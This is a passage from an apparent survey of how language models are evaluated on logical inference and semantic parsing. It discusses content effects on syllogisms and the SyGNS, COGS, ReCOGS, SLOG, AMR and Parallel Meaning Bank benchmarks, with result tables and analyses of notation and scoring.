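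Errors in the answer key can look like content effects too. Muhamad and colleagues give this argument as an example of Gemini's bias towards plausible conclusions: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, therefore some vehicles are bikes. Gemini answered "valid", but the key has "invalid". The competition follows Aristotle in assuming that "every bike is a vehicle" implies that there are bikes, and under that assumption the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument of the same form about birds and explain that it is valid but not a proper syllogism, because one term appears in all three sentences. Gemini may therefore have reasoned correctly and been marked wrong only because the argument isn't a proper syllogism.

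Of the 31 errors their system made on the 500 syllogisms and the official test, Kartáč and colleagues considered only six to be clear mistakes. They attributed ten to wrong labels and 15 to differences between Aristotelian and modern logic. For example, they took "It is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean that not all flowers are plants, but it was labelled as if it meant that none are.

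### From syllogisms to ordinary text

Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found content effects beyond syllogisms, in several kinds of argument built from "if", "and" and "or". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the design to arguments about what people ought to do. These arguments are still short and follow a fixed pattern, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary text.

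McKenna and colleagues' results give some idea of the difference. Besides Levy/Holt, they tested the mostly news-based pairs from the first PASCAL challenge. The table shows how many points each model lost when its beliefs conflicted with the label:

| Model | Levy/Holt | First PASCAL challenge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 57.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 47.6 | 3.7 |

The loss was much smaller on the news pairs, and for PaLM it almost disappeared. Longer premises may give a model more context. The PASCAL pairs had also been public since 2005, so the models may have memorised some of the answers, which would hide the bias. All three models are now several generations old.

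The bias would matter most where a particular document is supposed to settle the answer. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a staff rulebook. A model asked what the rules allow might answer from what it has read about other employers, and its answer could be true of many companies but wrong for this one. A researcher could test for this by writing rulebooks that differ from common practice and comparing the model's answers with those it gives for ordinary rulebooks.

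The methods that did best on syllogisms would be of little use on a rulebook. Muhamad and colleagues' lookup only handles arguments with exactly three terms, in which each sentence takes one of four forms, and it can fail even on a translated syllogism. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so one valid English argument had only two terms in French, and their program rejected it when working directly from the French. A rulebook contains conditions, exceptions, dates and pronouns, and most of its sentences don't fit any of the four forms.

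In ordinary text, it is also harder to tell when a model is wrong to use outside knowledge. Most annotators would want a model to infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris". But it should not infer that Google bought YouTube from the premise that Google owns it, even though the purchase is also common knowledge. The outside fact connects the premise to the hypothesis in the first case but replaces the premise in the second, and an answer of "entailed" does not show which way the model used it.

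## Semantic parsing tests on generated sentences

In first-order logic, "There are Algerians in Paris" becomes ∃x (algerian(x) ∧ in(x, paris)). A system can write this formula without knowing that Paris is in France, because it only has to translate the sentence, not decide what follows from it. Semantic parsing therefore removes two possible causes of error in NLI, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. A tester can also compare the formula with a reference, as in Bos's glass-box evaluation.

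Interpreting ordinary text requires some world knowledge. For example, a reader has to know that birds don't use telescopes to interpret "I saw the bird using a telescope". Several research groups have therefore generated their test sentences from a small grammar and vocabulary. The grammar produces each sentence together with its logical formula, so each sentence has one correct reading. The content words appear in the formula almost unchanged, so a parser can turn "wild cat" into cat(x) ∧ wild(x) without knowing what makes a cat wild.

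### Training on basic patterns in SyGNS

Yanaka and colleagues built SyGNS to find out whether a neural network that has learned some combinations of logical words can interpret new ones. The main experiment has four steps:

1. A grammar generates sentences with three types of quantifier: existential ("one", "a"), numeral ("two", "three") and universal ("every", "all").
2. One part of the training data combines the quantifiers with plain sentences, such as "Two tigers ran" and "Every tiger ran".
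3. The other part adds adjectives, adverbs, "and" or "or", but only to sentences with one chosen quantifier. If the choice is "one", the network sees "One small tiger ran" but never "Every small tiger ran".
4. The test combines these additions with the other quantifiers.

The training set has 12,000 sentences and the test set has 38,000. A second experiment trains networks on sentences with at most one embedded clause, such as "Bob liked a bear that chased all polite cats", and tests them on sentences with two or more nested clauses.

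Yanaka and colleagues tested a GRU, which reads one word at a time, and a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained both networks from scratch. If the networks had already learned from other text, the researchers could not have told whether an ability came from that text or from the SyGNS training data.

### Three notations and four scores

The networks learned to write meaning representations in three notations. For "One white dog did not run", these are:

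| Notation | Meaning representation |
|---|---|
| First-order logic | ∃x (white(x) ∧ dog(x) ∧ ¬run(x)) |
| Discourse representation structure, as a list of clauses | b1 REF x1; b1 white x1; b1 dog x1; b1 NOT b2; b2 run x1 |
| Variable-free formula | EXIST AND WHITE DOG NOT RUN |

Linguists usually draw a discourse representation structure as nested boxes, here b1 and b2. The clause "b1 REF x1" introduces an entity x1, and "b1 NOT b2" negates the contents of b2. The variable-free formula also has no brackets, and the order of its words determines how they group.

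The grammar simplifies some meanings. It treats "two" as if it were a property, so "Two cats ran" becomes ∃x (two(x) ∧ cat(x) ∧ run(x)). A logic program can't derive this from the matching formula for "Three cats ran", although three running cats include two. The grammar also settles some ambiguities by convention. It takes "All dogs did not run" to mean that no dog ran, while many English speakers would use the sentence to mean that some dogs didn't. The test would mark a parser wrong for choosing the second reading.

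Yanaka and colleagues score the output in four ways:

- **Exact match** counts an output as right only if it is identical to the reference. It rejects A ∧ B if the reference has B ∧ A.
- **Two-way theorem proving** uses a logic program to check whether the reference entails the output and the output entails the reference. If both hold, the formulas are equivalent, however different they look.
- **Polarity** concerns the direction in which a word can change without making a true sentence false. If one dog ran, then one animal ran, so "dog" can become more general and its polarity is upward. If all dogs ran, then all white dogs ran, so here "dog" can become more specific and its polarity is downward. The score compares the polarities of the words in the output with those in the reference.
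- **Partial clause matching** applies to discourse representation structures. A program finds the renaming of variables that makes the most clauses agree, then calculates an F1 score over the clauses.

### New combinations and deeper clauses

The table gives exact-match accuracy in first-order logic for networks that saw adjectives and other additions only with "one":

| Quantifier in the test sentence | GRU | Transformer |
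|---|---|---|
| Existential | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Numeral | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| Universal | 3.1% | 8.3% |

The networks evidently learned that "a" behaves like "one", but not that an adjective modifies its noun in the same way after any quantifier. Networks with 27 million parameters did no better than those with 10 million. But when the training data included the additions with "one", "two" and "every", the GRU scored at least 91% on "a", "three" and "all" in every notation, and the Transformer at least 99.9%. Most of the failures therefore disappeared once the networks had seen the additions with one quantifier of each type.

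Word order also mattered. After learning the additions with "one", the Transformer scored 26.8% on sentences with adjectives and 54.3% on those with "and" or "or". An adjective comes between the quantifier and the noun, whereas "and cried" comes at the end and leaves the familiar part of the sentence intact. Adding a negation made little difference, presumably because the training data already contained negated sentences.

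On deeper sentences with two embedded clauses, neither network scored above 0.61% by exact match in any notation. One test sentence begins with "All lions that did not follow two bears", adds that the bears chased three monkeys, and ends with "did not cry". Both networks began correctly with the lions but left out the crying. The Transformer also left out the bears and added someone called John.

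Yanaka and colleagues then gave the networks about 2,000 training sentences at each depth, using the quantifiers "one", "two" and "every", and tested them on sentences with the other three quantifiers. The Transformer scored 76.3% in first-order logic with two embedded clauses but 4.4% with four, so unfamiliar depth was not the only cause of its errors.

### Two misreadings of "Every wild cat escaped and ran"

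One test sentence shows what a formula can add to an NLI label. The GRU left out "wild", and the Transformer put it on the wrong side of the arrow:

- Reference: ∀x ((cat(x) ∧ wild(x)) → (escape(x) ∧ run(x)))
- GRU: ∀x (cat(x) → (escape(x) ∧ run(x)))
- Transformer: ∀x (cat(x) → (wild(x) ∧ escape(x) ∧ run(x)))

The GRU's formula means that every cat escaped and ran. The Transformer's means that every cat was wild, escaped and ran. Now suppose that an NLI system reads the premise in one of these ways, reads the hypothesis correctly and reasons perfectly:

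| Reading of the premise | "Every wild cat ran" | "Every cat ran" | "Every cat was wild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| "Wild" left out | entailment | entailment | neutral |
| "Wild" after the arrow | entailment | entailment | entailment |

Both faulty readings give the right answer for "Every wild cat ran", because if all cats ran, the wild ones did too. They also give the same wrong answer for "Every cat ran", where the correct label is neutral because the premise leaves open whether the tame cats ran. An NLI test with these two hypotheses would record the same success and the same error for both readings. A system that read the premise correctly but answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped would get the same result.

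The third hypothesis separates the two misreadings, but a tester would probably not think to include it unless they already suspected that a system might move "wild" to the other side of the arrow. With the formula, the tester can see the mistake without having to guess it first.

The training data may have encouraged this mistake. The Transformer had seen adjectives only with "one", and the formula for "One wild cat ran" is ∃x (cat(x) ∧ wild(x) ∧ run(x)). Terms joined by ∧ can be reordered without changing the meaning, so this formula doesn't show whether "wild" belongs with the noun or the verb. After "every", the noun and the verb are on opposite sides of the arrow, so moving "wild" from one side to the other changes the meaning. English word order suggests the right answer, but the training data may not determine it by the strict standard that Geiger and colleagues proposed for fair tests.

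The four scores treat the two misreadings differently. The values below apply the scoring rules to this one sentence. The last row assumes that each network made the same mistake in a discourse representation structure, and it gives all clauses equal weight:

| Score | "Wild" left out | "Wild" after the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Theorem proving | output entails reference, but not the reverse | output entails reference, but not the reverse |
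| Polarity of upward words (F1) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Polarity of downward words (F1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Partial clause matching (F1) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Theorem proving can't distinguish the two formulas, since both are stronger than the reference. The polarity score can, because "wild" should have downward polarity but has upward polarity in the Transformer's version. Clause matching gives both formulas a high score, although the first wrongly includes every tame cat and the second implies that no tame cats exist.

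In the prover's results for the whole test, the Transformer's output entailed the reference in 83.4% of cases with universal quantifiers, while the reference entailed the output in 21.1%. On numerals the imbalance was reversed, at 21.1% and 91.3%. Yanaka and colleagues attribute this to the networks often leaving out the adjective or other addition. Leaving "small" out of "Two small cats ran" produces a weaker claim, which follows from the original, but leaving "wild" out of a sentence about every wild cat produces a stronger claim, which entails the original.

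The Transformer's results on numerals should be read with caution. The prover found 12.4% of its formulas equivalent to the reference, yet 18.1% matched the reference exactly. This should be impossible for a single set of outputs, because identical formulas are always equivalent. The figures may come from different training runs, since the same kind of Transformer scored 12.2% on exact match in a comparison of model sizes.

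### The same sentences in another notation

A parser has to write a notation as well as interpret a sentence, and the results depend heavily on which notation it writes. The next table concerns numerals only, again for networks that had learned the additions with "one":

| Network | First-order logic, exact match | Variable-free, exact match | Discourse structure, exact match | Discourse structure, partial matching |
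|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 7.6% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 86.0% |
| Transformer | 18.1% | 20.7% | 96.9% | 99.7% |

The Transformer appears to have almost mastered these sentences in one notation but to fail on most of them in the other two. The English sentences and the training set-up were the same each time, so the English alone can't explain the low scores. However, networks that learned different notations may also have learned to interpret the sentences differently.

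Yanaka and colleagues conclude that networks generalise more easily when the notation is simpler, and rank variable-free formulas as the easiest. The Transformer's results on numerals don't fit that ranking. Similarity to the training formulas may matter more than simplicity. In the variable-free notation, "All small cats chased Bob" and "Two small cats chased Bob" differ by one word:

- ALL AND CAT SMALL EXIST BOB CHASE
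- TWO AND CAT SMALL EXIST BOB CHASE

In first-order logic, the first sentence needs ∀ and an arrow, while the second needs ∃ and no arrow. A Transformer that had learned adjectives and other additions with "two" scored 90.9% on universal quantifiers in the variable-free notation and 0.0% in first-order logic. It could have reached 90.9% largely by replacing TWO with ALL, so a high score in a convenient notation may not mean that the model understands "all" better.

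The scoring method also matters, since the GRU's 12.7% and 86.0% describe the same outputs. A developer would think the parser had failed almost completely if given only the first score, but would probably look for a few small mistakes if given only the second. Harmless differences in form are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the prover found only 10.4% of the GRU's first-order logic formulas for numerals to be equivalent to the reference.

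An exact-match score, like an NLI score, combines different abilities. If a parser interprets a sentence correctly with probability i and writes the notation correctly with probability n, and the two are independent, its exact-match score is about i × n. A score of 20% could come from a parser that interprets nearly every sentence correctly but usually gets the notation wrong, or from one that writes well-formed formulas but misinterprets most sentences. Unlike an NLI label, though, the parser's output is a formula that researchers can examine, and they can also change the notation and test again.

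### COGS and the details of its formulas

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had already used generated sentences to test models on new combinations. Their formulas describe events. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), which means that x_1 is a cat and is the one smiling in event x_2. The numbers are the words' positions, counting from zero, so "cat" is 1 and "smiled" is 2.

The test has 21 kinds of generalisation, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical. In these, a known word appears in a known structure, but the two never occur together in training. For example, "hedgehog" is only a subject in training but is an object in the test. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. The other three kinds are structural. One is the case from Moisio and colleagues' experiment, where phrases like "on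 the plate" follow only objects in training but follow subjects in the test. The other two nest phrases or clauses 3 to 12 levels deep, while the training sentences have no more than two levels.

Many of the sentences are odd, such as "The giraffe baked a cake", so guessing what is likely to happen wouldn't help much. The test does require some knowledge of words. The cobra in "The cobra froze" undergoes the freezing, while the cobra in "A cobra helped a dog" does the helping. But the training data supplies this knowledge through sentences like "The drink froze".

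Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on the generalisation set. They scored zero or close to it on the structural cases. In 90.3% of the errors on deep nesting, the network ended its formula too early. Pretrained models later did much better, but only on the lexical cases. T5 reached 97% on those but still scored 0% on phrases attached to subjects.

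Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argue that such zeros say too little about meaning, because details of the formulas that don't affect meaning cause many of the errors. They changed the training data in several ways and retrained a small Transformer:

| Change to the training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "x" and "_" from variable names | a name learned in isolation becomes an object | 62.4% | 81.1% |
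| Move some objects to the front of the sentence | phrase attached to a subject | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Also insert "um" at random | phrase attached to a subject | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Add phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship", with a new label | phrase attached to a subject | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| Add the same phrases with an existing label | phrase attached to a subject | 0.0% | 82.7% |

The first change removes symbols that are the same in every variable. In the original formulas, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times and before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A network may therefore learn to write "x" after a comma where a name belongs.

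The second and third changes shift the positions of words, which changes the numbers in the formula. In the original training data, phrases like "on the plate" always came late in the sentence and so had high numbers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering was the main obstacle to attaching phrases to subjects. But the largest gains came from the added phrases, which change the numbers and also provide examples of subjects with modifiers, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The test requires the network to infer that subjects can have modifiers. Moving objects and inserting "um" provide no such examples, and they raised accuracy only to about 20%. The jump from 24.7% to 82.7% is clearer evidence that notation matters, because the two versions of the training data differ only in the label for the added phrases.

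For the tests of deep nesting, Wu and colleagues joined training sentences to make longer ones with higher variable numbers. The new sentences were nested no more deeply than the originals, yet networks trained with them did far better than the best published models. Much of the earlier failure evidently came from sentence length and unfamiliar variable numbers.

ReCOGS, a revised test, combines several of these changes and gives variables random numbers. Its score, Semantic Exact Match, accepts any order of terms and any consistent renaming of variables. For example, table(46) AND sturdy(46) matches table(1) AND sturdy(1), but table(46) AND sturdy(7) doesn't, because the table and the sturdy thing may be different. The Transformer still scored only 4.5% on phrases attached to subjects, and an LSTM scored 13.4%. Both networks did better when the numbers again followed word order, so the original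 numbering had both helped and hindered them.

Simplifying a notation can also remove part of the meaning. Wu and colleagues criticise a variable-free version of COGS in which "A zebra needs to walk" becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)). This formula doesn't show that both mentions refer to the same zebra, so it could equally mean that one zebra needs another to walk. They consider the high scores on this version partly illusory.

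A reviewer of the paper worried about "LF hacking", in which researchers keep reformatting the logical forms to gain a few points. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but think such experiments can be useful if the new formulas mean exactly the same as the old ones. A failure that persisted across many equivalent notations would be better evidence that the model misreads the sentence than a failure in one notation.

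### SLOG and unfamiliar structures

Most of COGS is lexical, so a model can score over 80% overall while failing every structural case. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 17 structural cases, including relative clauses and questions. The terms of each formula were put into a standard order and the variables renumbered before the formula was compared with the reference. T5 scored 40.6% and LLaMA 40.1%. The AM-Parser, which uses a neural network to label the words and hand-written rules to combine them, scored 70.8%.

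SLOG also separates depth from length more carefully than COGS does. Training includes up to four levels of nesting, and some of the deeper test sentences have formulas no longer than those in training. On these, the models scored:

| Type of nesting, five levels or more | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases ("the cat in the box on the mat ...") | 37.0% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Clauses ("Ava said that Emma liked that ...") | 17.7% | 40.2% | 100% |
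| Centre embedding ("the cat that the dog chased held ...") | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

T5 and LLaMA scored zero on all three when the correct formula was longer than any in training. Length is therefore a large part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues found, but depth remains difficult when length is not an issue.

The formulas again helped to locate the errors. For "A cat on the mat froze", the neural models often wrote that the mat froze, taking the noun nearest the verb as its subject. The AM-Parser failed every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" because connecting "what" with "saw" requires a link that crosses another one. The version that Li and colleagues tested can't produce crossing links, and more training data of the same kind would not change that.

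### Results with pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models can attempt these tests without training on them, but they must then work out the notation from examples. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models ten COGS examples each. The models averaged 19.7%. GPT-4o scored 25.3%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 36.0%. The test items came from the ordinary COGS test, on which Kim and Linzen's small networks had scored at least 96%.

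The prompt given to GPT-4o didn't explain the notation or mention sentences and meanings. It described the inputs and outputs as grids or lists that followed some underlying pattern. A model that understood every sentence could still fail to discover from ten examples that the variables are numbered by word position from zero, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o understood simple English sentences worse than a small LSTM. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests prompted models on COGS-QL, a COGS variant with a simpler notation, so that the test depends more on combining meanings.

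The low scores of trained Transformers don't show a fixed limit of the architecture either. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written Transformer program that scores 100% by Semantic Exact Match on phrases and clauses nested up to 12 deep, in a version of ReCOGS that keeps the position-based numbers. So a Transformer can represent a solution, although this doesn't show that training would find it.

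On SLOG, recent gains have come from combining pretrained networks with grammar. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, used BERT to represent the words and trained a second, very small network to learn how they combine. The system scored 67.3% overall. Its score of 41.4% on the 1,000 questions whose nouns have modifiers averaged complete success on some structures with complete failure on others. When Wei grouped these questions by structure, the system got every question right in six groups and every question wrong in the other four. It could handle passive questions and questions about the subject, like "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", but not active questions about an object, like "What did the cat on a table see?"

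Wei's explanation for this split is doubtful because it depends on the claim that SLOG's training data contains no questions, whereas Li and colleagues list both "Who saw the cat?" and "What did Emma see?" among the training examples. The split doesn't depend on that claim, and it shows that even a single category's score can average over a structure the parser always handles and one it never does.

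*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) describes a second system, which replaces the learned combination with hand-designed rules that record whether a word combines with something to its left or to its right. It scored 75.9% with BERT and 90.7% with the larger DeBERTa-v3. However, Wei designed the word types to cover all the structures in COGS and SLOG, and added two of them to resolve particular ambiguities. Some of the success therefore comes from this design work, which a general-purpose model would not have to help it.

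Pretraining brings back the uncertainty that Yanaka and colleagues avoided. SLOG's training data leaves out sentences like "The cake on the table burned", but any pretrained model will already have been trained on many of them. A correct formula might then reflect either an ability to combine familiar parts or earlier exposure to the structure, as Li and colleagues point out.

Very deep centre embedding is a partial exception, because people almost never write it. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that extra training on rearranging sentences raised T5's accuracy on this case by 8 points with one version of the method and 14 with another. Wei's DeBERTa system scored 99.3% on it, but the system's hand-designed rules apply at any depth, so the score is not good evidence that DeBERTa itself learned to interpret such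 sentences.

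## Semantic parsing tests on natural text

The grammars behind SyGNS and COGS supply correct formulas for their test sentences, but no grammar does this for newspapers or web pages, so people have to write or correct the reference formulas by hand. They also have to deal with pronouns, names and words with several senses, which the generated tests mostly avoid. Interpreting these takes knowledge of the world, so errors in parsing ordinary text may be hard to explain for the same reason NLI errors are.

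### Two annotated collections and one score

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts, and the labelled edges are relations between them. Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use the sentence "The baker looked at the moon with the spyglass" in *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved*. In AMR's usual text form, it becomes roughly:

```
(l / look-01
   :ARG0 (p / person
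            :ARG0-of (b / bake-01))
   :ARG1 (m / moon)
   :instrument (s / spyglass))
```

The letters before the slashes are variables. The number in look-01 picks out one sense of the verb. ARG0 is the one who looks and ARG1 is what they look at. AMR splits "baker" into a person and an act of baking.

The Parallel Meaning Bank uses discourse representation structures, the nested boxes that SyGNS also includes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gaining More Insight into Neural Semantic Parsing with Challenging Benchmarks* that these structures, unlike AMR, cover negation, quantifiers and links between sentences. For "Bill did not commit the crime", the structure introduces a male person named Bill, makes him the Agent of an event of committing the crime, and negates that event. The concepts are entries in WordNet, such as male.n.02, the second noun sense of "male".

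Smatch, the usual score for AMR and now also for the Meaning Bank, breaks each graph into triples such as (l, ARG1, m), which means that the moon is what the baker looks at. Each node's label also counts as a triple. As in SyGNS's partial clause matching, a program finds the best pairing of variables and calculates an F1 score:

Smatch = 2 × shared triples / (triples in the output + triples in the reference)

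The baker's graph has five labels and four edges, which makes nine triples. If a parser attaches the spyglass to the moon instead of to the act of looking, eight triples are still right, and it scores 16/18, or 0.89. A parser that gets every edge right but writes "telescope" for "spyglass" also scores 0.89, even though its graph means nearly the same as the sentence and the first parser's graph wrongly places the spyglass with the moon.

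*Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) objects that Smatch gives a single total and little insight into which part of a parse failed, a complaint similar to the one about NLI scores. The total can also overstate a parser's quality. Recent AMR parsers' Smatch scores match or exceed the agreement between human annotators, yet Groschwitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which experts found only 62% of parser outputs acceptable.

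### Decisions behind a reference parse

Bos listed twelve features of meaning that annotators must decide how to represent, and left out several more to keep the list manageable. Some decisions are about how deep the analysis should go. An annotator can link a pronoun to the person it refers to or leave it unresolved, and can copy a date as written or convert it to a standard form. For other features, no choice is fully satisfactory. For example, first-order logic has no adequate translation of "most", and the relative scope of "not" and a quantifier is often unclear from a sentence alone.

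To show how far two reasonable analyses can differ, Bos wrote two for "A record date hasn't been set":

| Decision | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The event | set(e, u, x): u sets x in event e | set(e), patient(e, x): x undergoes the setting |
| "Record date" | nn(y, x): the two nouns form a compound | of(x, y): the date is "of" the record |
| Negation | not(e), a property of the event | ¬ applied to the date and the event together |
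| Tense | perfect(e) | the event leads into a state that holds now |

The choice about negation changes what the sentence entails. Taken literally, the first analysis introduces a date x, so it entails that there is a record date. The second is false only if there is both a record date and an event of setting it, so it leaves open whether there is a record date that nobody has set. A parser that produced one analysis would lose many points if the reference contained the other.

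Bos expected any representation to be an approximation and suggested annotating at several levels of depth, so that annotators could leave a difficult feature unanalysed. AMR instead has detailed guidelines that settle most of these choices. These guidelines make the reference more consistent, but a parser then has to learn them as well as interpret the sentence.

### Knowledge needed to choose a parse

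"Record date" also shows how knowledge gets into a parse. In financial news, it is the day a company checks who its shareholders are before paying a dividend. A reader who doesn't know this might think of a music release or a sporting record. Neither of Bos's analyses would reveal the mistake, because "nn" and "of" are vague enough to fit all three meanings.

AMR is more specific about some compounds. *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (Li and Fowlie, 2025) includes a graph that represents "opium production" as an event of producing, with opium as the product. "Factory production" would need a different edge, because a factory does the producing. The two phrases have the same grammar, so a parser has to know something about opium and factories.

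Other decisions in AMR need knowledge. A parser has to determine whether "run" means moving quickly or operating something. In "Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat", working out that "the president" is Obama requires knowing what a VP is, and "his" could still refer to either man. AMR also links names to Wikipedia pages, and a parser can't infer from grammar that the page for Zheng Chenggong is called "Koxinga".

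The baker's sentence is a clearer case because the grammar allows two complete readings:

- The baker used the spyglass to look at the moon.
- The baker looked at a moon that had a spyglass.

The first reading is right because people look through spyglasses and the moon doesn't have one. In "Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope", another sentence from Groschwitz and colleagues, the "with" phrase attaches to the noun "journalist". A journalist can have a telescope, and knowing someone doesn't require one. A parser that always attached such phrases to the verb would get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

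If a parser attaches "with a spyglass" to "the moon" instead of the verb, its graph shows the error but not the cause. The parser may not have learned what a spyglass is, or it may have learned this and still attach the phrase to the nearest noun. A tester could replace "spyglass" with the more common word "telescope". If the parser then attached the phrase correctly, the unfamiliar word was probably the problem.

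### Testing AMR parsers by phenomenon

The spyglass sentence belongs to the Granular AMR Parsing Evaluation Suite (GrAPES), which Groschwitz and colleagues built because Smatch hides errors like this one. It has 36 categories in nine sets. The best of the three parsers they tested was AMRBart, a language model fine-tuned on AMR graphs. It had a Smatch score of 84 out of 100 on the standard test, but its averages on the nine sets varied widely:

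| Set | Example | AMRBart |
|---|---|---|
| Reference that depends on context | "Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat" | 36 |
| Reference settled by grammar | "I raised my fists in self-defence" | 57 |
| New or deeper structures | "The astronaut who the girl who the boy hugged taught left" | 59 |
| Rare and unseen words | "centrifuge" | 38 |
| Names, dates and similar items | "Capitol Hill" | 88 |
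| Classifying and linking names | "LA" is a city | 60 |
| Choosing between word senses | "He used the tool" | 89 |
| Attaching phrases and arguments | "Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope" | 65 |
| Words that don't match single nodes | "baker", "Go!" | 68 |

For many categories, the suite checks only the relevant part of the graph. To test the spyglass sentence, it looks for the edge between the looking and the spyglass. A parser that labelled the spyglass "telescope" would fail this test too, because the edge would lead to the wrong label. Groschwitz and colleagues therefore report separately how often a parser produced the labels that the edge needs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough success rate for the edge itself:

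| Category | Correct edge | Labels present | Edge correct if labels present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passives ("I was seen") | 76% | 80% | about 95% |
| Verbs like "fall" ("I fell") | 71% | 79% | about 90% |
| Attachment of phrases | 66% | 95% | about 69% |
| Pronouns in Winograd sentences | 32% | 65% | about 49% |

Winograd sentences contain a pronoun that only common sense can resolve, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". AMRBart did best on the two categories that depend mainly on grammar and verb meanings, and worst on the two that need more knowledge of the world. The suite has only 40 Winograd items, so the 32% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. Groschwitz and colleagues also note that fine-tuned large language models had exceeded 95% on the original Winograd test, which only requires identifying what the pronoun refers to. AMRBart may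 have scored lower because it was a weaker model or because it had to produce a whole graph.

The low average for rare and unseen words partly reflects AMR's conventions. It includes unseen verb senses, on which AMRBart scored zero. The sense numbers are arbitrary, so even a person who understood "filled in for the usual news anchors" perfectly could not guess that the verb is labelled fill-in-07 without looking it up.

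AMRBart matched the whole reference graph 63% of the time on clauses nested up to ten deep. A closely related model fine-tuned on COGS had scored 0% on the COGS version of the task. Groschwitz and colleagues suggest that AMR's training text is more varied than COGS, which its designers deliberately restricted.

### Harder tests from the Parallel Meaning Bank

Zhang and colleagues argued that high scores on the Meaning Bank came partly from an easy test. The average test sentence had fewer than ten words. A random split had also put "I like chocolate ice cream!" in the training data and the same sentence with a full stop in the test. They divided the data more carefully and added two harder sets. One contains long texts. The other contains training sentences altered by substituting words or adding phrases, and the table shows these two kinds of change separately. It gives Smatch scores out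 of 100 for byT5, a pretrained model that reads text character by character, and for an older LSTM system:

| Test set | Example or description | byT5 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | mostly short sentences | 91.4 | 78.6 |
| Words substituted | "Bill was killed by an Irishman" | 93.1 | 90.8 |
| Phrases added | "My brother who is speaking English is rich" | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Long texts | 61 words on average | 5.5 | 43.7 |

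byT5's sharp drop in the last row probably has more to do with the length of the texts than with their meaning, so it doesn't show that the model can't interpret paragraphs. For a long text, byT5 has to read about 410 characters and write about 1,370, and 65% of its outputs weren't valid structures. The LSTM was much worse than byT5 on the standard test but much better on the long texts, which also points to length. Zhang and colleagues give length as the main reason for the drop, and warn that Smatch may be inaccurate on such long outputs.

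Even a test built around one phenomenon can suggest the wrong cause of a model's failure. For *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, Zhang and Bos (2025) collected 120 texts in which the reader has to supply a missing verb phrase, as in "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too". Gemma2-9B, a fine-tuned language model, scored 96.3 on the standard test but 78.1 on these texts. Anyone who saw only the two scores would think the model couldn't fill in missing phrases such as "like grapes".

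Zhang and Bos then read their best parser's output and found that it had failed to copy the missing material in only three of the 120 cases. Most errors were in the relation between the two clauses, the order of tense and negation, or the roles of the participants. More than half of the texts contain a negation, as in "but she didn't", so the parser was often failing at something next to the ellipsis. However, most of the texts contain only one verb phrase that could be copied, so the result doesn't show that parsers can choose well between several. An NLI test could have revealed the drop in accuracy, but Zhang and Bos needed the meaning representations to find its cause.

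### Overlap and logical equivalence

In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) checked parses with a theorem prover. They fine-tuned T5-Base to translate sentences from SICK into first-order logic. The model's formulas averaged 0.88 for overlap with the reference formulas, on a score similar to Smatch, but only 69% were logically equivalent to them.

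Those formulas used a standardised notation, with all the quantifiers at the front and the variables numbered from 1. In the original notation, the overlap was almost the same, at 0.87, but exact matches fell from 67% to 32%. Notation therefore affects results on these sentences, as it did on generated ones.

Some of the reference formulas may themselves be misreadings. A rule-based system generated them, and the researchers kept only the SICK pairs for which a prover using the formulas reached the official NLI label. But a wrong formula can lead to the right label, as the misreadings of "Every wild cat escaped and ran" did for one hypothesis.

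### Large language models as parsers

General-purpose language models were very poor AMR parsers at first. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 parse thirty sentences and judged the graphs by hand. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 always produced output that looked like AMR but identified the main event in only 40% of cases, and none of the models produced an acceptable graph. With five examples, GPT-4 identified the main event in 70% of cases, but only about 10% of its graphs were acceptable.

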